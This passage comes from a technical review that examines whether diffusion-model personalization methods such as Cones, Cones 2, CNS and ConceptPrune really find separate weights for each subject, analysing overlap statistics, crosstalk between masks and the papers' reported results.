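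The paper instead gives examples. In one, models that had learned a particular teddy bear were given the prompt "photo of a teddybear", without the identifier. The bears drawn by Custom Diffusion kept some features of the one in the photographs, while those drawn by Cones were more varied and closer to the original model's. In other examples, the masked model changes a man's expression, the color of an object, the background and the artistic style. A badly damaged model could hardly have drawn these images, so the masked model must have kept much of what it knew before.

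The teddy bear is the easiest case because the prior-preserving term trains the model on this kind of prompt. Ruiz and colleagues had already measured this sort of drift for DreamBooth. For unrelated prompts, one could give the original and masked models the same prompts and starting noise, and measure how much the pictures differ.

### Adding a subject and removing it

Researchers who want to know whether a part of a network is needed for something usually disable that part and check whether the ability disappears. Cones also disables weights, but the ability appears:

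| | Weights at their original values | Weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Something the model already knew | The model draws it | The model fails, if it needed those weights |
| A new subject in Cones | The model cannot draw it | The model draws it |

Removing the cat, the new subject, would mean resetting the weights to their original values. This is certain to work because it restores the model as it was before it was trained on the cat. It would work equally well for DreamBooth, which changes every layer, so the success of this kind of removal doesn't show where the model stores the subject.

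The single-subject results are decent evidence that Cones finds a small set of weights whose change alone produces the subject. But Liu and colleagues also say they want to learn "how the diffusion model memorizes subjects in its parameter space", and the experiment is less suited to that because the subject is only in the model after the weights are changed.

Restoring some of the weights would be more informative than restoring all of them. One could restore a random tenth of the concept neurons, then a fifth, and continue upward, measuring the likeness each time. If the cat still appeared with half of them restored, many would be unnecessary, and the figure of 1.32% would overstate how many the subject needs. If restoring some groups of weights reduced the likeness far more than restoring others, that would at least show which deletions the likeness depends on. Liu and colleagues do not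 report such an experiment.

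## Do subjects combine when their sets are joined?

A user who has taught the model a cat and a wooden pot will probably want them in one picture. The usual method is to train on both subjects together. In Cones, Liu and colleagues instead find the concept neurons for the cat and the pot in separate searches, then set both sets to zero at once. Joining the sets, which they call concatenation, requires no photographs or new gradients.

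They report that the model then draws both subjects when the prompt contains both identifiers, and they interpret this as an "intrinsic affine semantic structure" in the model's parameters, meaning that adding the weight changes together also combines the subjects. The weight changes add up for any masks, as a matter of arithmetic, but the claim that the subjects also combine in the images could easily have been false.

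### Adding two masks

Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights. Let $A$ be a list with a 1 for each of the cat's concept neurons and a 0 everywhere else, and let $B$ be the same kind of list for the pot. Setting one subject's neurons to zero changes the weights by

$$\Delta_A = -A \odot \theta, \qquad \Delta_B = -B \odot \theta.$$

A weight belongs to the union if it is in $A$ or $B$ or both, which is the list $A + B - A \odot B$. Zeroing the union therefore changes the weights by

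$$\Delta_{A \cup B} = -(A + B - A \odot B)\odot\theta = \Delta_A + \Delta_B + A \odot B \odot \theta.$$

If the two sets share no weights, the last term is zero and the joint change equals the sum of the separate changes. If they share a weight $\theta$, adding the separate changes would subtract it twice and leave $-\theta$. The last term adds $\theta$ back, which sets the weight to zero.

Two random masks satisfy the same equation. Weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning add in the same way, so one can sum the changes from two DreamBooth runs and apply them to the original model. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this kind of weighted sum as perhaps the most straightforward way to merge personalized models, but explains why it often damages the subjects.

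### Why the sum can still interfere

A weight in a key or value matrix acts on every token in the prompt. Write $c_{\text{cat}}$ for the text features of the cat's identifier and $W$ for a value matrix. With both changes in place, and no shared weights, the value for that token is

$$c_{\text{cat}}(W + \Delta_A + \Delta_B) = c_{\text{cat}}(W + \Delta_A) + c_{\text{cat}}\Delta_B.$$

The first term is what the cat's mask would produce alone. The second is the effect of the pot's mask on the cat's token, which is zero only if the pot's deletions cancel out or miss that token's features entirely. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* derives the same term for fine-tuned models and calls the resulting damage "crosstalk".

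Disjoint sets don't prevent this, as an example with a single output channel and three weights shows. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the cat's token has features (1, 0.5, 1), and the pot's token has features (0.5, 1, 1). The cat's set contains only the first weight, and the pot's set contains only the second.

| Weights set to zero | Value for the cat's token | Value for the pot's token |
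|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First (the cat's set) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second (the pot's set) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the cat needs a value of 0.4 and the pot needs 0.5, each mask gives the right value when used alone. Together, the masks give both tokens 0.2, which is wrong for both subjects and no longer distinguishes them in this channel. Whether such errors harm a real network's output depends on their size across all its channels and layers.

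The search does nothing to keep them small, since the loss for the cat includes no pictures of the pot.

To prevent crosstalk, the weight changes for different subjects must respond to different directions in the input, which is a stronger condition than changing different weights. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* tries to meet this condition. It writes the change for subject $i$ as a product $A_i B_i^\top$ (these $A$ and $B$ are matrices, unrelated to the masks above), keeps $B_i$ fixed and trains only $A_i$. Each $B_i$ consists of random columns from one large orthogonal matrix that all users share, so two subjects rarely get the same columns. The change for one subject has no effect on the part of the input orthogonal to its columns. This reduces crosstalk but does not eliminate it, because the text features of a real subject usually have components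 in nearly every direction.

Even strict orthogonality may not be enough to keep concepts separate. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA modules, which are small trained matrices added to a frozen model, typically with one module per object or style. They forced the outputs of merged modules to be orthogonal, which rules out direct interference, but this did not separate the concepts in the pictures.

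Changing the keys adds another risk, because keys help determine where in the picture a word acts. *ConceptSplit* (Lim, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that modifying the key matrix can disrupt attention and mix the subjects, so it adapts only the values, one token at a time. Cones deletes weights from both the key and value matrices, for all tokens.

Researchers were still working on interference in 2026. *SeqLoRA* (2026) treats it as the central challenge of combining separately learned concepts, and describes a tension between keeping the weight changes orthogonal and leaving them enough freedom to capture each subject well. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) likewise reports that naive merging often fails to preserve every concept. *LILAC* (2026) argues that jointly trained methods such as Custom Diffusion have the same problem, because identities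 can blend whenever several concepts share one set of weights. It would be remarkable if plain unions of Cones masks reliably avoided this interference.

### What plain concatenation produced

In the main example, Liu and colleagues joined the sets for the cat and the wooden pot and put both identifiers in the prompt. The pictures they show contain both subjects. This is a meaningful result because the search had not tested the two masks together, and the toy example above shows how joining them could have failed.

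The Cones paper also compares concatenation with merging two Custom Diffusion models by solving a constrained optimization problem instead of training again on all the photographs. It judges Cones much better in image quality and in generating the right subjects in the published pictures. This is the fairest comparison for the additivity claim, since both methods start from separately learned subjects. But it consists of example images, without alignment scores, votes or a count of how often either method failed.

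A third test adds the subjects one at a time. The model first learns a dog, then Liu and colleagues search for a chair's concept neurons while keeping the dog's at zero. In their images, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion largely lose the dog after learning the chair, while Cones retains both subjects better.

Part of this advantage follows from the rules of the search. A weight at zero has a score of $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta = 0$, so the search for the chair cannot restore weights deleted for the dog, whereas the rival methods can overwrite anything they learned earlier. But the chair's deletions still act on the dog's token, and the model could still generate the dog, which is some evidence that crosstalk was tolerable for this pair. This is weaker evidence for concatenation, because Cones searched for the chair's neurons with the dog's mask already in place.

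### Searching again inside the union

Liu and colleagues found that they could improve on the plain union by running the mask search again. The second search uses the sum of all the subjects' concept-implanting losses and considers only weights already in the union. They say this removes "subtle conflicts" between the sets.

They call the step fine-tuning, but its output is another mask. For each weight in the union, the step can restore the original value or leave the weight at zero. It can't delete any weight outside the union. In the toy example, it might restore the second weight if deleting that weight hurts generation of the cat more than it helps generation of the pot.

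This further tuning uses the photographs of all the subjects together, which concatenation was supposed to make unnecessary, and it has to be repeated for every new combination. It is optional for drawing a cat with a pot, but the claim to be the first to draw four subjects in one image depends on it, at least in the March 2023 version of the paper. In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues claim impressive results for "even four or more subjects" but no longer mention the tuning.

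### Scores for two, three and four subjects

Liu and colleagues scored combinations of subjects in the same way as single subjects. The table gives text alignment first and image alignment second.

| Method | Two subjects | Three subjects | Four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.264 / 0.630 | 0.223 / 0.584 | 0.219 / 0.553 |
| DreamBooth | 0.283 / 0.673 | 0.263 / 0.631 | 0.238 / 0.597 |
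| Custom Diffusion | 0.314 / 0.685 | 0.289 / 0.669 | 0.269 / 0.632 |
| Cones | 0.337 / 0.698 | 0.301 / 0.685 | 0.285 / 0.653 |

Cones has the highest score in every column. Its lead over Custom Diffusion in image alignment grows from 0.003 for a single subject to 0.021 for four. The margin is small but consistent, and Cones also got more votes in the user study. With four subjects, it got 227 of 600 votes for matching the prompt, against 199 for Custom Diffusion. The vote on likeness was close to a tie, at 212 to 205. Each comparison covered only three combinations of subjects, and participants again saw the best two of 50 images.

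Every method's image alignment falls as subjects are added, partly because of how the score is calculated. It compares the entire picture with photographs of one subject at a time and averages the results. A picture of a woman with earrings and sunglasses beside a lake resembles a photograph of the earrings less than a picture of the earrings alone would, even if every subject's likeness is perfect. The average can also hide a missing subject.

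Some subjects go missing because the original model already has trouble drawing several things from one prompt, not because of the masks. Liu and colleagues got better pictures when they combined Cones with Attend-and-Excite, a method that adjusts attention during generation so that the model doesn't neglect words in the prompt.

The paper does not say whether the Cones scores come from plain unions or from masks after the further search. The scores probably include the search, because Liu and colleagues attribute their four-subject results to it and present the tuning-free comparison under a separate heading. So the scores show that Cones can find a mask for several subjects at once, but they don't measure how well separately found masks combine.

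### How much do the sets overlap?

Liu and colleagues suggest that joining the sets works partly because the concept neurons of different subjects are well disentangled. Their evidence is that the sets for the cat and the pot share only 2.42% of their neurons in the one layer they plot.

That sounds low, but two small sets chosen at random would hardly overlap either. Suppose each set contains a fraction $s$ of the $n$ weights in a layer, independently of the other. On average, $s^2 n$ weights are in both sets and $(2s - s^2)n$ are in at least one. The expected overlap is the ratio,

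$$\frac{s^2}{2s - s^2} = \frac{s}{2 - s}.$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove the general version, for two sets of different sizes, in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted to know when two species share more habitats than chance would predict, and they recommend judging an overlap by its distance from the expected value, not just its size.

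At the average density of 1.32%, two random sets of neurons would overlap by about 0.66%. The sets for the cat and the pot overlap by 2.42%, more than three times as much. In a layer of 640 × 640 weights, for example, each set would contain about 5,400 weights. Two random sets would share about 71 of them, while sets with a 2.42% overlap would share about 256.

However, Liu and colleagues do not give the density of the concept neurons in that layer. If each set filled 4.7% of it, chance alone would predict an overlap of 2.42%, and if the sets were denser, 2.42% would be less than chance predicts. So the overlap is low mostly because both sets are small, and it doesn't show whether the model keeps the two subjects apart.

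A cat and a wooden pot are also an easy pair. The overlap between two cats, or between two searches for the same cat with different random noise, would be more informative, but the paper reports neither. If repeated searches for one cat shared only a few percent of their neurons, a low overlap between a cat and a pot would mean very little.

And as the toy example showed, two sets can share no weights at all and still interfere.

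The other overlap figure compares two ways of making a mask for both subjects. Liu and colleagues joined the separate sets, and they also ran a new search on the summed loss without restricting it to the union. The two masks share 53.27% of their neurons. Two random masks of this size, each about 2.6% of the weights, would overlap by about 1.3%, so the agreement is much too large to be chance, though it is far from complete. If the masks are equally large and the figure is an intersection over union, about 70% of the weights in each mask are also in the other.

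A good deal of agreement follows from the method itself. The slope of a sum of losses is the sum of the slopes, so at the start of the search a weight's joint score is simply its score for the cat plus its score for the pot. Take a threshold of 1:

| Score for the cat | Score for the pot | In the union? | Joint score | In the joint mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1 | Yes | 1.4 | Yes |
| 1.3 | −0.6 | Yes | 0.7 | No |
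| 0.7 | 0.6 | No | 1.3 | Yes |

Weights that matter to one subject and hardly affect the other are included in both masks, which explains the agreement. In the second row, the subjects conflict because deleting the weight helps the cat but hurts the pot. The weight in the third row helps both subjects a little. If most weights are like those in the first row, the two subjects have largely separate effects, at least to first order, and the 53.27% overlap is modest evidence for that. It is better evidence than the 2.42% because it depends on how the deletions affect both losses.

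Liu and colleagues say that, for two subjects, a joint search from scratch works about as well as searching from the union. With more subjects, they find the summed loss harder to optimize and starting from the union more stable. They give no scores for this comparison.

### Masks larger than their parts

A union of sets can't contain more weights than the sets have in total, and the further search can only make it smaller. The average mask sizes that Liu and colleagues report exceed this limit for three and four subjects.

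| Subjects | Reported mask size | Most that average single-subject sets could fill | Stored index file |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.32% | 1.32% | 1.43 MB |
| Two | 2.43% | 2.64% | 3.41 MB |
| Three | 4.54% | 3.96% | 4.96 MB |
| Four | 7.01% | 5.28% | 7.75 MB |

Four sets would have to contain at least 1.75% of the weights each on average to reach 7.01%, even if they did not overlap. The subjects in the four-way combinations may have had unusually large sets, although single-subject sets vary by only about 0.29 percentage points. The search settings may also have differed. Liu and colleagues generally used a base learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, but used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for single-subject generation because it gave better results there, so the joined sets may not be the ones behind the 1.32% figure.

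The larger masks may also have come from a joint search over all the attention weights. Such a search can pick up weights like the one in the third row of the previous table, which no single-subject set contains. The number of training steps also grows in proportion to the number of subjects, so each weight has more steps to build up a high total score. A joint search would explain the sizes, but it contradicts the procedure in the paper, which confines the further search to the union.

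The file sizes are also inconsistent. For one, three and four subjects, a file takes about 1.1 MB per percent of the weights. For two subjects it takes 1.4 MB per percent, so at least one number in the two-subject row is probably wrong. The two-subject file is also more than twice as large as the single-subject file, although the union of two average-sized sets should need at most twice the space.

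Whatever the explanation, the masks for three and four subjects are not simply unions of typical single-subject masks, which is another reason to treat the scores as results for a joint method.

### Cones 2 replaces the masks with vectors

Mostly the same group stopped using weight masks within about three months. In *Cones 2*, Liu and colleagues teach the model each subject by learning one vector, and let the user specify where each subject should appear. They later published it at NeurIPS as *Customizable Image Synthesis with Multiple Subjects* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

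Their first complaint about the older methods, including Cones, is that joint training has to start over for every combination, so a model that has learned subjects A and B can't be reused for A, B and C. Twenty subjects make 190 possible pairs and 4,845 possible groups of four. Their second complaint is that subjects interfere with each other. Some fail to appear, and others take on each other's features, especially when they are similar.

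The Cones paper classifies Cones as a joint method. One of its tables shows the number of training iterations for Cones growing with the number of combinations, as it does for DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. Plain concatenation would need only one search per subject, so its training iterations would grow no faster than those for the new vectors. The paper doesn't explain why it leaves this option out, but concatenation probably didn't work well enough to be the main version of Cones.

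To learn a dog's vector, they fine-tune the text encoder (the part of the model that turns the prompt into features) on photographs of the dog. A second term in the loss penalizes any change to the features of the other words. They then compare the tuned encoder $E^*$ with the original encoder $E$ on a set $C$ of 1,000 sentences that contain the word "dog", written by ChatGPT, and average the difference at that word:

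$$\Delta_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(E^*(c)_{\text{dog}} - E(c)_{\text{dog}}\big).$$

To generate an image, the method restores the original encoder and adds $\Delta_{\text{dog}}$ to the features of "dog" in the prompt. The value for that token becomes $(c_{\text{dog}} + \Delta_{\text{dog}})W$. The vector for a second subject, such as a mug, is added to the features of "mug" and doesn't enter this expression, so the term that caused the crosstalk between masks is gone.

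The subjects can still compete for the same part of the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore ask the user to draw a box for each one. During generation, their method raises the attention scores of each subject's token inside its own box and lowers them inside the boxes of other subjects. In their tests, only raising the scores still mixed the subjects' features, and only lowering them left some subjects out.

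Both methods were compared on Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, with Cones trained for 1,200 steps per subject. The last column shows how often people recognized a given subject in a picture.

| Subjects | Method | Text alignment | Image alignment | Subject recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Cones | 0.292 | 0.685 | 57.50% |
| Two | Cones 2 | 0.309 | 0.708 | 69.75% |
| Three | Cones | 0.281 | 0.663 | 37.94% |
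| Three | Cones 2 | 0.304 | 0.689 | 64.42% |
| Four | Cones | 0.271 | 0.638 | 28.75% |
| Four | Cones 2 | 0.299 | 0.673 | 59.08% |

With a single subject, Cones and Cones 2 were practically tied. With four, people recognized the subjects about twice as often in Cones 2's pictures. The 28.75% for Cones is an average over the individual subjects, so the share of its pictures in which people would recognize all four can't be higher and is probably much lower. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion did slightly worse than Cones, at about 25% each. The claim that Cones handles four subjects better than those two methods therefore holds, but its success rate is poor.

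Cones 2 has an advantage in this comparison because its users supply a layout and the other methods get none. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by adding their layout guidance to the original Cones and asking for two particular dogs in a garden. The pictures improved, but the dogs still took on each other's features. Crosstalk should be worst for pairs like this, because both identifiers stand next to the word "dog". Their text features are therefore probably similar, and a deletion meant for one dog will tend to affect the other about as much.

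Cones 2 gives unreliable results with more than six subjects, and the boxes have to roughly match what the prompt describes.

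## Do later personalization methods find separate neurons for each subject?

Later methods select a different set of weights for each subject, but the sets overlap a good deal. The methods need an extra loss term to stop subjects from damaging each other through shared weights.

The best documented of these methods is Concept Neuron Selection (CNS), which Liao and colleagues presented in October 2025. It is meant for a user who teaches the model a cat this week and a teapot next week, and wants one model that can draw everything it has learned so far. Training on the teapot tends to overwrite what the model learned about the cat, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. CNS tries to limit this by changing only a few weights for each subject.

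CNS trains the weights it selects, rather than setting them to zero as Cones does. A concept neuron in CNS is a weight that training may change for a given subject, while the rest of the image network stays frozen.

### How CNS selects the weights

The selection needs no gradients and no training:

1. A captioning model describes each of the subject's photographs in words.
2. For each caption, CNS scores every key and value weight in the cross-attention layers. With $c_{mi}$ for text feature $i$ of token $m$, the score is
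$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_m c_{mi}^2},$$
the size of the weight times the norm of the text feature that it multiplies. The formula comes from a method for pruning language models.
3. CNS keeps the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each row of the matrix.
4. It then keeps only the weights that it selected for every photograph of the subject. Liao and colleagues call these base neurons.
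5. It repeats the scoring for 20 diverse prompts. Weights that it selects for all 20 are "general neurons", and it removes them from the subject's set.

The weights that remain are the subject's concept neurons. They make up about 5% of the weights searched (roughly 960,000 of 19.2 million) and about 0.13% of the whole model. CNS trains them for 500 steps together with the embedding of V*, which takes about four minutes on one graphics card.

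In step 3, a "row" in the code is probably the set of weights that feed one output channel, because PyTorch, the usual software for these models, stores matrices that way. The paper's equations instead give each matrix one row per text feature. All the weights in such a row multiply the same feature, so a caption would scale their scores equally and could never change which 30% score highest. The selection can depend on the caption only if a row contains the weights that feed one output channel.

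Here is an example with one output channel and four weights, where CNS keeps the top two.

| Weight | Size | Feature norm, cat caption | Score | Feature norm, pot caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | **0.9** | 1 | **0.9** |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | **1.0** |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | **0.8** | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

CNS selects weights 1 and 3 for the cat and weights 1 and 2 for the pot. If weight 1 is also among the top two for all the diverse prompts, it counts as general, which leaves weight 3 for the cat and weight 2 for the pot. Weight 4 is too small to be selected for either caption, even though its text feature has the largest norm. Concept neurons in CNS therefore tend to be medium-sized weights, large enough to reach the top 30% for some captions but not for all.

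### Two cats with the same caption

The photographs affect the selection only through their captions. Two different tabby cats whose photographs all had the caption "a tabby cat on a sofa" would get the same concept neurons. Step 4 helps remove the sofa if the other photographs show different backgrounds, but it can't add details about the particular cat that the captions leave out.

CNS selects weights for a description that many cats would fit, whereas Cones selects them by how well the model reconstructs the photographs themselves. In CNS, the particular cat only comes in during training, through the new values of those weights and the embedding of V*.

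Liao and colleagues tested the selection with text alone. They started from the prompt "Rainy beach, orange sky, palm trees, green sand, calm ocean" and replaced one word at a time until none of the original words was left. The more words two prompts shared, the more their selected weights overlapped. This confirms that the selection follows the wording, as one would expect from the formula. The experiment didn't test whether the selected weights are related to an individual subject.

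### The sets overlap far more than chance

Liao and colleagues found that about 53% of the weights in the top 30% were selected for every prompt they tried, so most of these weights are not specific to any one prompt. If 30% of the weights were selected at random for each prompt, 20 prompts would have practically none in common.

They conclude that these weights serve image generation in general. But the weights may also score high simply because they are large. A weight's size is the same for every prompt, so a very large weight, like weight 1 in the example, will score high for almost any text, whether or not it does anything important for image generation.

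Even after CNS removes the general neurons, the sets of two subjects have an average overlap of 0.24. Two random sets, each with 5% of the neurons, would have an overlap of $0.05/(2-0.05) \approx 0.026$ by the chance formula used to compare the cat and the pot in Cones, so the actual overlap is about nine times as high. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.24 means that about 39% of each subject's neurons also belong to the other subject.

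Across all seven subjects in a group, the overlap is 0.02. The union of the seven sets is at least as large as any one set, so at least 19,000 weights must belong to all seven subjects, whereas seven random sets of this size would be expected to share less than one. The groups are also varied. One contains three animals, two objects and two styles, so a weight that belongs to every subject in it is hardly specific to any of them.

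The sets are clearly not separate, but their overlap isn't good evidence that the subjects have features in common. CNS can only select weights that are close enough to the cut-off for the caption to make a difference. If these made up 15% of all weights, two sets drawn at random from them, each containing 5% of all weights, would overlap by 0.20, which is nearly the reported value. A better baseline would be the average overlap between sets selected for pairs of unrelated captions.

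Liao and colleagues expected some sharing and built a safeguard into the training. Let $W_0$ be the original weights, $W_{m-1}$ the weights after the previous subject, and $W_m$ the weights during training on the new one. The mask $M$ is one for every weight that belongs to the new subject and to at least one earlier subject. The loss gets an extra term,

$$L_{reg} = \lambda_1 \lVert M \odot (W_m - W_{m-1}) \rVert + \lambda_2 \lVert M \odot (W_m - W_0) \rVert.$$

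The first part keeps shared weights close to the values that earlier subjects rely on. The second keeps them close to their values in the original model, to protect its general abilities. If every subject had its own neurons, $M$ would be zero everywhere and the term would have no effect.

### Selected weights against random ones

CNS includes a control with random weights, which Cones lacks. Liao and colleagues randomly picked the same number of cross-attention weights as CNS would select and trained them in the same way. In another test, they trained CNS's selected weights without the regularizer. The last row of the table, taken from their main comparison of methods, shows Textual Inversion, which trains only the embedding of V*.

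| Weights trained | Regularizer | One subject: image / text alignment | Several subjects: image / text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 73.15 / 73.30 | 65.05 / 72.92 |
| Selected | No | 73.06 / 74.65 | 66.89 / 77.02 |
| Selected | Yes | 74.88 / 76.95 | 67.21 / 79.22 |
| None | No | 72.76 / 72.69 | 65.30 / 65.00 |

With the regularizer on, the selected weights outscore the random ones by 1.73 points on image alignment and 3.65 on text alignment with one subject. With several subjects, the leads grow to 2.16 and 6.30 points.

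The lead of 1.73 points is large relative to the narrow range of scores. With one subject, training the selected weights raised image alignment by 2.12 over Textual Inversion, while training random weights raised it by only 0.39. The comparison is rough, because Textual Inversion trained its embedding for 1,500 steps instead of 500, but it suggests that random weights added little likeness beyond what the embedding alone could provide. Liao and colleagues also show pictures in which the model with random weights fails to learn the subjects properly.

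So the choice of weights appears to matter, but the reason is less clear. At least three explanations don't require a subject to have its own neurons.

One is that CNS favors weights whose text features are large for the subject's captions. Changing $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the key or value of token $m$ by $c_{mi}\delta$, so the same change has more effect on the picture when made to one of these weights. Liao and colleagues train with Adam, which moves most weights by similar amounts per step, so the selected weights have an advantage over random ones from the start. Removing the general neurons probably reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

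The selected weights may also suit cats in general, so that any cat's set would work for any other cat. One could test this by training the model on the cat while updating only the neurons selected for a second cat, and then only those selected for the wooden pot. If the second cat's neurons worked as well as the cat's own and the pot's did not, the weights would be specific to the category. If the pot's neurons worked too, the selection would mostly be finding weights that are easy to train. Liao and colleagues do not report either test.

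The third explanation is forgetting. CNS learns seven subjects in a row, so the scores can reflect both how well the model learned a subject and how much it retained after later training. The selected sets might do better partly because they leave out the general neurons, which every prompt depends on. A control with random weights outside the general neurons would separate this benefit from the benefit of choosing weights by caption.

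With one subject, selected weights without the regularizer score 73.06 on image alignment, while random weights with it score 73.15. The regularizer, which protects shared weights, thus did about as much for likeness as choosing the right weights. The table has no row for random weights without the regularizer, so it can't show whether the two benefits are independent.

Liao and colleagues also report no measure of spread for the scores. They used three groups of subjects, with 35 prompts for single subjects and seven for combinations, and kept the best of 50 images for each prompt. The scores for combinations may therefore depend on as few as 21 images per method. As with Cones, keeping only the best image hides how often a method fails.

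Liao and colleagues do not include Cones among their baselines or establish whether the weights they select for a subject are the ones Cones would have set to zero. There is little reason to expect much agreement, since the Cones score, unlike the CNS score, depends on the slope of a loss.

### Other ways of choosing a subject's weights

*SCNS*, a 2026 successor to CNS, aims for a "minimal yet sufficient set of concept-specific neurons". It treats the selection as a submodular problem, meaning that each additional weight adds less when the set already contains similar ones. A greedy procedure adds weights that cover something new and penalizes those that earlier subjects depend on. On average, it changes 0.41% of the model's parameters per subject, about three times the share that CNS changes, although Liao and colleagues also call their own changes minimal. The number of neurons found for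 a subject seems to depend mostly on the method used.

*C2P-VAR* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) again uses gradients to select weights. It computes the gradient of the loss on the subject's own images for every cross-attention weight, and trains the weights with large gradients, whether positive or negative. Unlike CNS, it can select different weights for two cats with the same caption.

The important weights changed over the course of training, so the method recomputes the set every few epochs and, at the end, records every weight that was ever in it. This suggests that a subject's set of neurons isn't fixed, because it also depends on how much of the subject the model has already learned.

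Recomputing the set raised the average DINO score for likeness over eight subjects from 65.28 to 68.17. A regularizer on the weights that subjects share raised it much more, from 54.32 to 64.54. As in CNS, much of the success comes from managing the overlap between subjects. The main ablation has no row for randomly chosen weights, so it doesn't show how much the gradient-based choice contributes.

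### Tests on newer generators

The experiments on Cones and CNS all used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. As of October 2026, neither method appears to have a published test on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which are newer and stronger open models.

Li and colleagues came closest to replicating CNS when they adapted it to Infinity to compare with their own method. Infinity predicts an image as a series of grids, from coarse to fine, rather than by diffusion, but it does have cross-attention layers. They generated 200 images per subject and averaged over all of them, without picking the best.

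With one subject per picture, CNS had the lowest average DINO score of the eight methods, 45.31, compared with 50.60 for LoRA and 68.17 for Li and colleagues' method. Its text alignment was the second highest. High text alignment with low likeness would be consistent with a model that puts a dog in the requested scene but doesn't reproduce the specific dog.

Li and colleagues deliberately included two similar dogs among their subjects. CNS scored about 45 points below Li and colleagues' own method on each dog, but at most about 21 points below it on the other six subjects. We would expect this if CNS gave two dogs with similar captions nearly the same weights, so that learning one damaged the other. The evidence is only suggestive, because ordinary LoRA training also did badly on the first dog, and Li and colleagues, whose method competes with CNS, may not have adapted CNS as well as possible.

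SDXL still has separate cross-attention layers, so Cones and CNS should carry over to it with little change. They are harder to apply to FLUX, which has parallel branches for the prompt and the image that exchange information in shared attention layers (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*).

In the older Stable Diffusion models, the text features $c$ are the same in every cross-attention layer and at every denoising step, so CNS can compute its scores from the caption alone. In FLUX, the text features change from block to block as they mix with the image. A CNS score would then depend on the layer, the denoising step and the unfinished image, so computing it would require running the model many times and averaging the results. Cones could still compute its gradients, but there would be less reason to search the key and value matrices, because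 text no longer enters through a few isolated matrices.

Zarei and colleagues choose which parts of a newer model to train, but they select whole blocks rather than neurons. Their method measures how much the words for a concept contribute to the image in each block. For personalization, they tested it on PixArt-α, a transformer that still has cross-attention, and trained nine of its 28 blocks. The resulting model followed prompts better than one with all its blocks trained, and the training did less damage to related subjects, such as other breeds of dog. They select the blocks by the subject's category, so every dog gets the same nine. The result supports training only part of the model, but it isn't evidence that individual dogs have separate parts.

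*Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to representing each subject with a small set of components. The method leaves the original weights of PixArt-Σ unchanged and adds a dictionary of new vectors, called atoms, to the model's attention layers. Only a few atoms are active for each input. About 40 atoms were enough to draw a subject, and four gave its basic structure, including its pose and color.

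An atom is more like a neuron in the usual sense than a Cones weight is, because it has an activation that varies with the input. But the method creates the atoms during training and forces most of them to be inactive, so the small number of active atoms is partly a design choice. The demonstration used a single image and the same prompt as in training, so the four atoms may encode that photograph, including the pose, more than the subject.

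Recent work on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX personalizes the models by adding LoRA matrices. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each of ten subjects on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) fine-tunes FLUX with a framework that also relies on LoRA modules. Separate adapters give each subject its own weights only because the researchers put them in separate files.

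## Do concepts the model already knew have neurons of their own?

Stable Diffusion could draw parachutes and churches from the start, unlike the user's cat, so researchers can disable weights and see what the model can no longer draw. If parachutes have neurons of their own, setting those neurons to zero should stop the model from drawing parachutes without affecting anything else it draws.

The results come fairly close to that. Deleting about a thousandth of the weights stops the model from drawing parachutes in most pictures, and it can still draw most unrelated things. But it often gets worse at drawing related concepts, and an unusual input can often make it draw parachutes again.

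### ConceptPrune deletes the busiest weights

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) searched the feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of its attention layers. A feed-forward network follows each pair of attention layers and processes each location in the picture separately. Its first matrix turns the features at a location into a longer list of hidden activations $h$, and its second matrix $W$ turns $h$ back into features. ConceptPrune deletes weights only from $W$.

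It ranks them by the Wanda score, the pruning score that CNS later applied to text features:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \lVert h_j \rVert.$$

Here $\lVert h_j \rVert$ is the norm of hidden unit $j$'s activations over all prompts and image locations. Pruning normally deletes the weights with the lowest scores, because the model can do without them. ConceptPrune deletes weights with high scores:

1. It runs the model on target prompts, such as "a parachute in a garden", and on reference prompts, such as "a garden", with the same starting noise.
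2. At each denoising step, it computes every weight's score for both sets of prompts.
3. A weight is a "skilled neuron" at that step if it is in the top 2% of its row for the target prompts and scores higher there than for the reference prompts.
4. It takes the union of the skilled neurons over roughly the first 10 of 50 steps and sets them to zero for good.

In the second condition of step 3, a weight has the same size $|W_{ij}|$ under both sets of prompts, so its score rises exactly when $\lVert h_j \rVert$ rises. The condition therefore selects hidden units that are more active when the prompt mentions a parachute, and the top-2% rule then decides which of their outgoing weights to delete. ConceptPrune, like Cones, treats single weights as neurons, but it selects them using the activations of hidden units, which is closer to how neuroscientists find concept cells.

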